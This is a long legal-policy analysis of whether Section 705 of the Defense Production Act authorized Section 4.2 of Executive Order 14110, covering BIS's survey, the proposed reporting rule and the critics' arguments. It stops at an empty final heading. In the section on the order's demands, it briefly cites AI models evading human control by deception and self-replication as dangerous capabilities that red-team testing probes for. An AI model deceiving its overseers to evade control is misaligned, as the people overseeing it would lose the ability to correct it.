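# The dispute over whether the Defense Production Act allowed Biden's AI reporting mandate

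## What the order required and which legal power it used

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require the developers of the largest AI models and the owners of the largest computing clusters to report to the federal government. This section relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 (the Act), a Korean War law that allows presidents to direct, fund and study industry for the national defense. Republican members of Congress, Republican state attorneys general and free-market policy groups objected that the Act gave no power to require such reports. The Commerce Department disagreed, citing the Act's information-gathering clause, Section 705. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

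### The Defense Production Act

*The Defense Production Act of 1950* originally had seven titles. The four that granted powers to requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labor disputes and restrict credit are no longer in force. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes what the remaining three do.

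Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of a firm's other business and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, grants and purchase commitments to firms that expand production for the national defense. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including those to obtain information from businesses, form voluntary agreements with industry and block certain corporate transactions. Presidents have used the Act for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula deliveries.

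That range is due in large part to Title VII's definition of "national defense", which covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, "any directly related activity", emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Biden could tell the Secretary of Commerce to ask AI companies for their test results, but the companies had to answer only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gave the president power to compel them. The Supreme Court applied that rule in 1952, when it stopped President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. The legal question for the AI mandate is therefore whether the Defense Production Act covers what the order demanded.

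### Section 705

Section 705 of Title VII (50 U.S.C. 4555) allows the president, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to obtain information from any person, inspect books and premises, take sworn testimony and "require such reports and the keeping of such records". The demand must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act or of the regulations and orders under it. Congress added a sentence providing that the power includes gathering information for "industry studies" of how well American industry could meet national defense needs. "Person" covers corporations and other organized groups as well as individuals.

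The president must also issue regulations that set two conditions on using the power. A competent authority must first define the inquiry's scope and purpose, and officials must be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A firm can supply certified copies instead of moving its original records, and a person under subpoena has the right to a lawyer.

Officials may not disclose information that the president deems confidential, or for which the firm has requested confidential treatment, unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The same maximum penalties apply to a firm or individual that willfully refuses to report. If a court orders someone to obey a subpoena and they defy the order, the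 court can punish them for contempt. The fine is negligible compared with the cost of training a large AI model, so the prison term is the more serious threat. A pending bill would raise both fines to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026.

Under Section 707 of the Defense Production Act, nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result from complying with a rule or order under the Act, even if a court later holds that rule or order invalid. This protection mattered to any company that doubted that the mandate was lawful but did not want to fight it.

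Most of the Act is temporary, and its expiry date has moved several times since Biden signed the order. In 2023 the date in Section 717 was 30 September 2025, so the Act was in force for the whole life of the mandate. Congress then let it lapse in October and November 2025, revived it until 30 January 2026, and in December 2025 extended it to 30 September 2026. A draft stopgap funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) replaced that date with 11 December 2026. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reported that the President signed a stopgap law on 2 September that funds the government until the same day. If the enacted text kept the draft's wording, the Act now runs to 11 December 2026. The information power in Section 705 lasts longer under its own text, for as long as the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter".

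### What Section 4.2 demanded

Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties.

The first requirement applied to companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose AI model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control by deception. Models met this definition even if they had safeguards against such uses.

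These companies had to provide information "on an ongoing basis" about three matters:

- their current and planned training activity, including the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and possessed the model weights (the numerical values that a model acquires in training, and with which anyone who has the hardware can run it), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find dangerous abilities or flaws in an AI system, and what the company had done in response.

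The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce agency, was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any red-team testing they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's potential to copy or spread itself. This paragraph of the order did not require companies to run tests, change a model or wait for permission before releasing one.

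The second duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained models on it. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

Biden left the thresholds to the Secretary of Commerce but set interim ones. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster was covered if it was in a single data center, had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

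The order invokes the Defense Production Act as a whole, "50 U.S.C. 4501 et seq.", without naming a section, but its wording leaves little doubt about which power Biden meant. Title I of the Act deals with contracts and the allocation of supplies, and Title III deals with finance. The order called for "information, reports, or records", the three things that Section 705 lets the president obtain. The Commerce Department later confirmed in writing that the order relied on Section 705.

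Other paragraphs of Section 4.2 called for American cloud-computing providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Biden based these paragraphs on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so they are not part of the dispute over the Defense Production Act.

### The survey and the proposed rule

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already used Section 705 to survey other industries, was responsible for carrying out the mandate. It began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, to the companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.

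A survey is a single request, but the order had called for continuing reports, so on 11 September 2024 BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS quoted Section 705 as its legal authority, cited a 2012 order that had delegated the president's power under that section to Commerce, and argued that the defense industry would come to depend on such models. The proposal placed the new duties in BIS's existing regulations on industrial base surveys, the mandatory questionnaires it uses to assess whether an industry can support the national defense. The public had until 11 October to comment, the 30-day minimum that Section 709 of the Act requires.

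BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and applied it to "any AI model training run". A firm therefore had to notify BIS based on computing power alone, before anyone had judged whether the model was dangerous. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data. For computing clusters, it kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the connection speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center, so linked machines at several sites could count as one cluster.

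The BIS draft went further than the order in one respect. It listed four topics on which BIS would question companies and described all four as required by Section 4.2, but only the first three appear among the order's demands. The fourth is "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models" or to risks of concern to national security. BIS also reserved the right to ask about other topics.

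BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all well-resourced technology companies. It said the training threshold was higher than all or virtually all models then in use had reached. It estimated the reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time. The number of companies covered was bound to grow as training runs got larger, unless Commerce used its power to raise the thresholds.

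### How the reporting would have worked

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025 and a firm planned a training run on rented machines that would start in August, finish in September, and use 2 x 10^26 operations, twice the threshold.

The firm would first have had to email BIS by 15 April, listing every covered activity it planned up to 15 October, including the August run. BIS would then have sent questions on training, security, weights and red-team results. The firm would have had 30 calendar days to answer, so questions that arrived on 1 May would have needed answers by 31 May. If BIS had told the firm on 10 June that its answers were incomplete, a corrected version would have been due 14 days later, on 24 June, with another 14 days for each further round. The firm would have had 7 days to answer clarifying questions, though it could have asked for more time.

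The next quarterly notice, due on 15 July, would also have needed to include the run, which had not yet begun. So would the 15 October notice, since BIS explained that firms should report activity from the quarter just ended and plans for the following six months.

After finishing the run, even if the firm planned nothing further of that size, it would have had to confirm this to BIS on each of the next seven quarterly dates, from 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027. It could then have stopped reporting until it again had something to report. One training run of a few weeks would have kept the firm in contact with BIS for more than two years, mostly through a short email every three months.

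### The fate of the rule

The proposed rule never took effect. To make it final, BIS would have had to publish it again with written responses to the comments, and it appears never to have done so. Trump revoked the order little more than three months after the comment period closed. It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the draft. The January 2024 survey is therefore the only round of reporting that BIS is known to have carried out under the mandate. BIS had cited the Act, the 2012 delegation and Biden's order as authority for the rule. The revocation removed the order but did not change Section 705 of the Act.

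## What the words of the statute support

No court appears to have ruled on whether Section 705 covered the AI mandate. Many critics argued from the general purpose of the Defense Production Act, but the smaller number who addressed the clause the Commerce Department used raised objections that are harder to answer.

### The text in favor of the mandate

Section 705 applies to "any person", so it covers companies without defense contracts. The president may demand what is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", which leaves a court little room to find that he asked for too much. The power also "includes" industry studies. Lawyers usually read "includes" as introducing an example, in which case the president can order other kinds of inquiry.

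The Act's definition of national defense adds to this breadth, particularly because it covers critical infrastructure. The Act defines this as physical or "cyber-based" systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, including the economy and public health. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model refers to the same three concerns. But the order covered models because of the harm they might do, not because losing them would be debilitating. A model that could help an attacker shut down a power grid is not part of the grid, though officials who know what the model can do may be better able to protect the grid.

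The only real limit in Section 705 is that the information must serve "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. The government has to name a specific task under the Act that the information would help it carry out, such as deciding whether to subsidize an industry, and a general wish to make AI safer is not enough.

### BIS's reasons for wanting the data

BIS tried to make that link in its September 2024 Federal Register notice. It quoted the first sentence of the Act's definition of national defense but left out the second, which covers critical infrastructure. Its case therefore rested mainly on the needs of the defense industry, and it gave four reasons.

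The first was supply. BIS wrote that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to make their equipment more accurate and maneuverable, makers of satellites and radar used it to remove noise from signals, and cybersecurity firms used it to detect attacks faster. It expected dual-use foundation models to improve all these products. It wanted to know how many American companies were developing such models, planned to do so or had the necessary hardware, so the government could decide whether to stimulate development.

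BIS's second reason was reliability. Military products that contain an unpredictable model could cause fatal accidents, so BIS wanted to know how companies trained and tested their models. The third was cybersecurity, because the government could not rely on a model that an enemy could disable or manipulate. Finally, BIS needed the red-team results to prepare the defense industry for foreign adversaries or terrorists who might use the models to develop weapons.

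The supply argument fits the Act best. The government can hardly spend Title III money sensibly without knowing what the industry already produces. Questions about reliability and cybersecurity also fit, as long as they concern whether defense firms can use the models.

Hostile use is harder to fit within the Act. BIS said that test results would help the government decide whether to invest in the defense industry to counteract dangerous capabilities, which is a Title III decision. But it also spoke of ensuring "adequate safeguards" against theft and misuse, and the Act has no title on product safety. The closest provision is the Title I power to allocate materials. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the legal think tank Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), said the government could in theory use that power to reserve scarce chips for companies that met licensing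 conditions. The memo called such a use of Title I unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, and noted that no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

BIS published these reasons more than ten months after Biden signed the order. Critics who spoke in early 2024 could respond only to the order, which contained little about defense suppliers.

### The lack of an emergency

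In late June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo how the Act could be the right authority for the mandate. He said that the Act was meant to secure munitions in wartime, that the country was not at war, and that the AI developers had nothing to do with defense supply chains. Raimondo replied, "Yes, it's not tanks and missiles," and listed AI, semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones as the technology of the modern world. The exchange appears in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), a post by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group that opposed the mandate.

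Other critics also said that the Act was for emergencies. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, told a March 2024 hearing that if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one, so the president's new powers had no logical end (House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, was a witness at the hearing. His written testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), added that the order neither identified an emergency nor specified when it would end. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) repeated the argument in its comment on the proposed rule.

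The statute's text does not support this objection. Section 705 does not mention war or emergency, and another provision of the Act refers to defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". A survey of what an industry can supply is also most useful before a crisis.

Raimondo had a good reply to the point about munitions, since the Act's definition of national defense has long covered more than weapons. But she did not explain how test reports from AI companies would help the government administer the Act. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, she also implied that Commerce was using the Act because Congress had not given it newer tools. The group correctly responded that a lack of tools does not create legal authority.

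### Production and regulation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the House Oversight Committee that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by turning a law meant to encourage production into one that restrains innovation. He quoted a February 2024 letter to Raimondo in which 20 Republican state attorneys general said the order was about regulating technology, not producing anything. The Utah Attorney General, who led the group, said its position was that the Act lets the president order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of AI.

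That description is fair for Title I but poor for the Act as a whole. Title VII includes powers that do not themselves produce anything, such as the power to block corporate transactions and the information-gathering power in dispute. Replying to the critics, Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that nothing in the Act confines it to encouraging defense production, and that presidents of both parties had used it for other purposes, such as stopping Chinese firms from buying American semiconductor companies.

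Chilson gave the House Oversight Committee a more careful version of the argument. He said there was no threat to the supply of AI because the United States led the world and the order itself described AI capabilities as advancing rapidly. Even if there had been a threat, he argued, reporting would not increase production. He also argued that the president could not use the Act to preempt Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills at the time.

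His point about supply is relevant to Section 705, but it does not defeat the mandate. The clause does not require a shortage before the government may ask questions, and a study that finds ample supply still counts as an industry study. A country can also have many AI models without having any that are reliable and secure enough for a weapons system. The order's stated aim of ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" is also at least partly about supply.

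The claim that reporting produces nothing is true of every survey under Section 705, so it cannot show that this one is unlawful. Chilson made an argument closer to the statute's text in his written testimony. He identified Section 705 as the likely authority and observed that the government mostly used it to learn where Title III money should go. He argued that Section 4.2 would do nothing to expand capacity and might discourage companies from building larger models. BIS later said it wanted the data partly for investment decisions. The risk that companies would hold back to avoid reporting bears on whether the mandate was wise, but Section 705 does not make the government's power depend on it.

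The attorneys general also said the order gave Commerce a "gatekeeping function", in a passage quoted by Fox News, and their letter objected to mandatory testing. Both objections overstated what Section 4.2 did, because the reporting paragraph did not require companies to get permission or run tests.

The attorneys general also made a legally more serious accusation in the letter when they called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for finding out who was developing AI and pressing those companies to make models that suited the Biden administration. If that were true, the demand would have failed on the wording of Section 705, because the information would not have served the administration of the Act. The demands give this theory little support, since they concerned security, model weights and tests for dangerous capabilities. The theory would have been stronger if BIS, which was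 free to add topics, had asked about political content.

### The link to national defense

Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student, made the most developed argument against the mandate in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. She conceded that Biden had "plausibly" drawn his authority from Section 705 and that its words give a president significant discretion. But she pointed out that this discretion extends only to administering the Act, which is meant to keep goods and services critical to national defense available. She argued that the order pursued other goals, such as preventing discrimination, disinformation and job losses, and that AI was in any case not in short supply.

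Mehra took her test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court case about an order President Clinton issued under a procurement law. On her reading, a president must show a clear "nexus", or connection, between an order and the purposes of the statute it relies on. A lawful AI order would also have to address specific, identifiable threats and tangible defense needs.

This argument addresses the statute's text, because it relies on the only limit in Section 705, but it has two weaknesses. The list of social harms that Mehra quoted comes from the order's opening section, which introduces the whole order, including many parts unrelated to the Defense Production Act. Her brief, published in January 2025, also does not discuss the reasons BIS had given four months earlier, which were mostly about defense. A court would probably have wanted to know whether those reasons were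 Biden's own or a later attempt to repair the order.

Mehra also accepted that a president could use the Act to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities, if the purpose was to guard against foreign adversaries. She would even have accepted an order requiring developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter cyberattacks, which is more than Section 4.2 required. She therefore objected far more to Biden's justification than to mandatory reporting itself.

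When Mace asked whether a president could use the government's reasoning to demand sensitive plans from firms in any emerging technology, Chilson told the House Oversight Committee that the order offered "no limiting principle". The need for a link to the Act is a loose limit, since a determined official could connect most advanced technologies to national defense. Congress is responsible for much of this breadth, as even opponents of the mandate said. Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024), in *Letter for the Record AFPF on the Defense Production Act*, complained to a House subcommittee that the Act itself lacked checks and balances. That is a better reason for Congress to amend the law than for a court to ignore its text.

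### Constitutional objections

Chilson is right that only Congress can make laws, but the Act is itself legislation. His argument that it cannot replace legislation therefore helps the critics only if Section 705 does not cover the mandate. If the section does cover it, Biden was using a power that Congress had given him, and bills pending in 2024 could not take that power away before they passed.

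Some of the order's defenders answered this objection poorly. Representative Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, told the House Oversight Committee that Congress's failure to act had created a vacuum that almost required the president to act. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, likewise said that the administration had invoked the Act in the absence of congressional action. Inaction by Congress may be a good political reason for an order, but it does not give the president legal power to compel private companies.

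Mehra raised the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. Under the doctrine, courts hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in a statute unless Congress clearly granted them. Mehra acknowledged that courts had traditionally applied it to agency regulations and said only that they might extend it to executive orders. Finalizing BIS's proposed rule would have removed that difficulty, because the rule would have been an agency regulation.

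It is less clear that the reporting was significant enough. Mehra gave no figure for its cost but pointed to the expense of preparing disclosures, possible delays to products and the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024. After surveying its members, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said that BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year was too low. But even ten times as many hours would be the work of about 25 full-time employees across the whole industry, and no company had to delay a product while BIS read its answers. The critics had a better chance with the doctrine's political side, because the mandate was the federal government's first compulsory reporting system for the largest AI models and Congress was still debating how to regulate them.

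Mehra weakened her own argument by noting that courts defer more when Congress gives the president power over matters where he already has some constitutional authority, such as foreign affairs. She expected courts to defer to President Trump if he required disclosures to guard against foreign adversaries. BIS made a similar claim about foreign adversaries, so Biden's lawyers could have asked for the same deference.

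The free speech objections concerned what officials might do with the information. Thierer warned the House Oversight Committee of "jawboning", or informal government pressure on companies over speech, and Chilson expected users to avoid telling AI tools things the government might dislike. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentioned the First Amendment when Mace asked whether the government should decide what counts as disinformation. A court could take up such a complaint if officials misused the reports, but it would be harder to bring one against a demand for the results of a bioweapons test.

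The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called the mandate a violation of AI developers' privacy and property rights. The confidentiality rule in Section 705 answers part of this complaint, but it does less to reassure a company that fears hackers. Mace reminded the witnesses that someone had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before.

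### LawAI's verdict

The LawAI memo, written before BIS proposed its rule, called the public arguments against the mandate "legally dubious", such as the arguments that the Act is about production and not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. It also called the use of Section 705 aggressive and unusual for peacetime, and said it raised potentially troubling issues of executive overreach.

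By October 2024, Bullock was more confident. He wrote that the criticisms reflected legitimate concerns about presidential power but "were not legally sound", and that the policy case against the mandate was much stronger than the legal one. He quoted a 2021 paper by Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who had found Section 705 clearly written and its authority strong but had predicted that any use of it on AI companies would cause controversy. Bullock was not neutral, since he favored the rule as policy, but he was right that most critics had not engaged with the clause.

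Bullock also rejected the idea that reporting under Section 705 must end. Chilson had argued that the Act did not let a president manage an industry on an "ongoing" basis. The text supports Bullock, because it lets the president act "by regulation" and require people to keep records, both of which normally involve continuing duties. Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* noted that BIS's existing survey regulations required nobody to report until BIS had sent a survey. But that limit was in the regulations, which BIS was proposing to amend, not in the Act.

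The companies and trade groups that commented on the rule mostly did not question its legality. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer questions, and no leading AI developer objected to mandatory reporting in principle. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, accepted BIS's role under the Act but complained about the burden. Companies have many reasons not to challenge a regulator, so their silence is only weak evidence that the mandate was lawful.

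### The demands one by one

Some of the mandate's demands fit Section 705 much better than others, though the mandate is treated as a single thing in the legal arguments. The count of developers and computing clusters is the easiest to defend, because finding out who can train large models, and with how much computing power, is close to the Act's description of an industry study. Many of these companies had no defense contracts, but that does not matter because the government also needs to know about potential suppliers.

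The statute probably also supports questions about the security of model weights, though BIS's cybersecurity argument covers only some of them. An enemy who tampers with a model can make it useless to the defense firms that rely on it, but theft leaves the original working, so the government's interest in theft must rest on what the thief might do with the copy. That is still a concern about foreign adversaries, and Mehra accepted that a properly justified order could require companies to disclose their vulnerabilities.

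The demand for red-team results on biological weapons is harder to justify. The results are almost no help in judging whether a defense firm can use a model. BIS needed a longer chain of reasoning: tests show that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the government concludes that the risk of an attack has grown, and it uses Title III to pay for more production of vaccines or protective equipment. This reasoning is plausible. According to the LawAI memo, the Defense Department used Title III to award $138 million for vaccine supply chains in May 2020. The Act's definition of national defense also includes homeland security and emergency preparedness, which largely concern events that have not happened yet. But if officials wanted to use the results to make a company fix its model or keep it off the market, they would have needed another law.

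The weakest demand was for "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security, which BIS had added to the three demands in the order. Bullock, who supported the rule, said BIS had extremely broad freedom to choose its questions. He reported that OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI was available. The demand is also hard to reconcile with the condition that officials define an inquiry's scope and purpose before it begins. A company that received an unexpected question could reasonably have asked which decision under the Act the answer would inform. BIS could have solved the problem by stating a purpose for each new set of questions, or by dropping the item from the final rule.

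## What past use of the survey power shows

The Commerce Department used Section 705 to survey companies long before Biden's order. These surveys were compulsory and covered many industries, including AI. But they mostly dealt with business conditions, and firms had no continuing duty to report after answering one.

### How industrial base surveys work

Karan Bhatia, then a senior Commerce official, told the Senate Banking Committee that requests for a survey usually came from the armed services, Congress or industry (Bhatia 2003, *Statement of Karan K. Bhatia*). He said the government used the results to measure an industry's ability to make products such as high-performance explosives, or how much American weapons depended on foreign materials. He named four studies then under way, on parachutes, batteries for munitions, shipbuilders' subcontractors, and textiles and clothing.

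The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out its survey procedures in *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015), a regulation that the AI rule would have amended. In a 2025 notice, BIS said that most of its surveys cover employment, supply chains, finances, production, technology, research, investment, competitive outlook and export controls. It gave their frequency as "On Occasion" and described responses as mandatory under Section 705. The notice concerned a generic clearance, a single approval that covers many different questionnaires and so lets BIS finish its studies sooner.

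The maximum penalty for refusing to answer a survey is the same whether the survey covers parachutes or AI. At a March 2024 House Oversight Committee hearing, Representative William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether a company's chief executive or board members could go to jail over the AI reports. Neither witness he asked could tell him. Section 705 punishes "any person" who willfully refuses to answer, which could include an executive, but executives of every other surveyed firm already faced that risk.

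It is unclear how many surveys the Bureau of Industry and Security has carried out. They extend well beyond weapons, since the bureau's *Industrial Base Surveys* page said that makers of drug ingredients had to respond under Section 705.

According to LawAI, BIS last assessed the American AI sector in 1994 and completed an assessment of information and communications technology supply chains in February 2022. These two assessments came closest to the subject of Biden's order, though it is unclear how many firms either one involved. The 2022 assessment is the weaker precedent because it is also unclear whether it used a compulsory questionnaire. The 1994 assessment is more useful to the mandate's defenders because Commerce was already treating AI as part of the industrial base 30 years before Obernolte objected, in 2024, that AI developers had nothing to do with defense supply chains. But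 it does not show that Commerce asked AI firms about dangerous capabilities in 1994.

### The Burchett exchange

On 21 March 2024, Representative Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked Thierer and Chilson whether the Act had "been used to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production". Thierer told the House Oversight Committee, "Not that I am aware of." Chilson said he had heard of a request under Biden's order but was not aware of an earlier one.

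The correct answer was yes. Bhatia had told Congress about the surveys in 2003, and BIS had regulations for carrying them out. Chilson's own written testimony for the hearing said that the government mostly used Section 705 to learn where Title III money should go. He may have understood Burchett to mean information that had nothing to do with production. If so, his answer is defensible, but it shows only that the AI mandate's questions had a new purpose, not that compulsory questions were new. The other two witnesses also spoke during Burchett's questioning, and neither mentioned the surveys.

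The request Chilson had heard about was presumably the January 2024 survey. The law firm Wilson Sonsini later reported in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers and Cloud Computing* that Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power. That survey was much closer to past practice than the rule BIS proposed in September.

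### Single surveys and continuing reports

LawAI raised a better historical objection than either witness. It observed that past surveys were "snapshots" of an industry, whereas Biden's order created an indefinite duty to report. LawAI thought most of the public arguments against the mandate were weak, so its doubts on this point deserve some weight.

| | Typical industrial base survey | Proposed AI rule |
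|---|---|---|
| Trigger | BIS sends the firm a questionnaire | The firm plans or carries out a large training run, or acquires a large computing cluster |
| Frequency | Occasional | Quarterly |
| Duration | Ends when the firm has answered fully | No end date, though a firm with nothing new to report could eventually stop |
| Subject | Mainly business conditions, production and technology | Training, security, model weights and red-team results |
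| Firms | Those that BIS identifies in the industry | Between zero and 15 at first, by BIS's estimate |

Some critics exaggerated the difference in frequency. Mace told the House Oversight Committee that the order made firms share their secrets "on a daily basis", but the order called for "ongoing" reporting, and BIS later proposed quarterly reports.

BIS answered the objection by saying that such a fast-moving industry needed an "ongoing assessment", as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. This answer is reasonable because, by BIS's estimate, few or no companies had crossed the thresholds in 2024, so a single survey would have missed most of the activity that the government wanted to follow. *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that BIS also expected to update its thresholds as the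 technology advanced.

BIS could have achieved much of this without a new kind of rule. Section 705 does not limit it to one survey per industry, so it could have sent the AI companies a new questionnaire every few months. If each of those surveys would have been lawful, a regulation requiring the same information on the same dates would seem to be lawful too.

The AI rule would still have differed from individual surveys in two practical ways. It would have required companies that BIS had never heard of to come forward, which is more useful to the government but also more demanding for the companies. Each new survey also gives officials a chance to reconsider its scope and purpose and to check whether another agency already has the data. Under a permanent rule, they could do this once and then not again for years. BIS could have addressed this by reviewing the rule at fixed intervals.

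The change in subject is harder to defend than the change in frequency. Ordinary surveys also cover technology and research, so the subjects overlap somewhat. But the Bureau of Industry and Security assured drug-ingredient firms that it would use their forecasts only for aggregate statistics and that their answers would not affect their eligibility for government funding. Red-team results are of little use in aggregate because the government needs to know what each model can do.

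When BIS announced the rule in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), it said the reports would help it assess "defense-relevant capabilities" at the frontier of AI research. Section 705 also uses the word "capabilities", but there it refers to what American industry can do to support the national defense, which is different from a model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

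### Earlier continuing duties

Continuing reports were not new to the Defense Production Act as a whole. Congress's *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992* requires any American firm that sells a weapon system or defense-related item abroad under an offset agreement worth more than $5 million to give the government information about the sale. Offsets are side deals in which an arms exporter compensates the buying country, for example by making some of the parts there. Like the AI rule, this duty has no end date and applies whenever a firm crosses a threshold. According to Bhatia, Commerce had used the power to study offsets and had sent Congress its sixth report on them by February 2003.

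However, the offset duty is in Section 309 and does not depend on Section 705. Critics could therefore argue that when Congress wanted firms to keep reporting, it said so and set the threshold itself. The government could reply that Congress may have wanted to require offset reports whatever a future president preferred, whereas Section 705 leaves the choice to the president. Both readings are plausible, so the example shows that standing reports are compatible with the Act but not that Section 705 authorizes them.

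A second provision of the 1992 law is closer to the AI mandate. Congress ordered the president to set up an information system on the defense industrial base, including a "systematic continuous procedure" for collecting and analyzing data. It also asked for a plan for a system that could identify weaknesses in the supply of critical components and technologies "on a timely, ongoing basis". The purpose was to find shortages and dependence on foreign suppliers, not to test products for danger, but the idea that the government should continuously monitor an industry predates BIS's mandate.

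The Act's origins also weaken the contrast between surveys and continuing reports. In a 2023 history, the Congressional Research Service traced the Act to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The 1942 act let the president obtain information, records and reports to enforce it. Officials could hardly have enforced the original Defense Production Act's wage and price controls with a single questionnaire, which is probably one reason Section 705 covers record-keeping as well as reports. Critics can fairly reply that those controls lapsed in 1953, and that a power suited to enforcing them has been needed less since then.

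### President Bush's objection

When President George H. W. Bush signed the 1992 amendments on 28 October of that year, he objected in his *Statement on Signing the Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992* to using Section 705 to collect data for the new information system. He wrote that subpoenas, search warrants and compulsory reports would "intrude inappropriately in peacetime" into the lives of Americans who owned businesses or worked in them. He thought such methods were unnecessary for national defense and inconsistent with those people's liberties. He told agencies to rely on voluntary responses unless the president specifically approved compulsion.

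LawAI quoted this objection as a sign that Biden's peacetime use of Section 705 was unusual, though it acknowledged that the objection was not legally binding. But Bush's instruction was narrower than the quotation suggests, because it applied only to the new information system. He added that agencies could keep using Section 705 for other programs under the Act.

Bush also wrote that Section 705 permitted the government to issue subpoenas, inspect premises and require reports for the new system, but he forbade those methods as a matter of policy. His reading of the law helps Biden's legal case, because the system was meant to gather information continuously and in peacetime. Even Bush's restriction had an exception for collection that the president specifically approved, and Biden ordered the AI reports himself. The statement still supports the critics as a warning about how such a power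 affects private businesses.

### The 2003 amendment

Eleven years later, at Commerce's request, Congress added the sentence in Section 705 about industry studies. Bhatia told senators that the department was confident its surveys were consistent with what Congress intended, but that making this explicit would be helpful. Representative Peter King, the New York Republican who introduced the House bill, had called its three amendments "mostly technical" at an earlier hearing, recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *H.R. 1280—The Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2003* (2003). The *Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2003*, which Congress passed that December, added the sentence under the heading "Clarification of Presidential Authority".

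This history rules out the broad claim that the Act was never meant for collecting information. Congress endorsed the surveys after Commerce told it that they covered industries as ordinary as textiles. Commerce had also relied on the general words of Section 705 for years before Congress mentioned industry studies, so the lack of a specific reference to AI or safety testing does not settle whether the Act allowed the mandate.

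It also gives the critics some support. Commerce wanted reassurance even for routine studies of what an industry could supply. King considered the change technical, so it is weak evidence that Congress meant to approve permanent reporting on a product's dangers.

### What a court could make of the record

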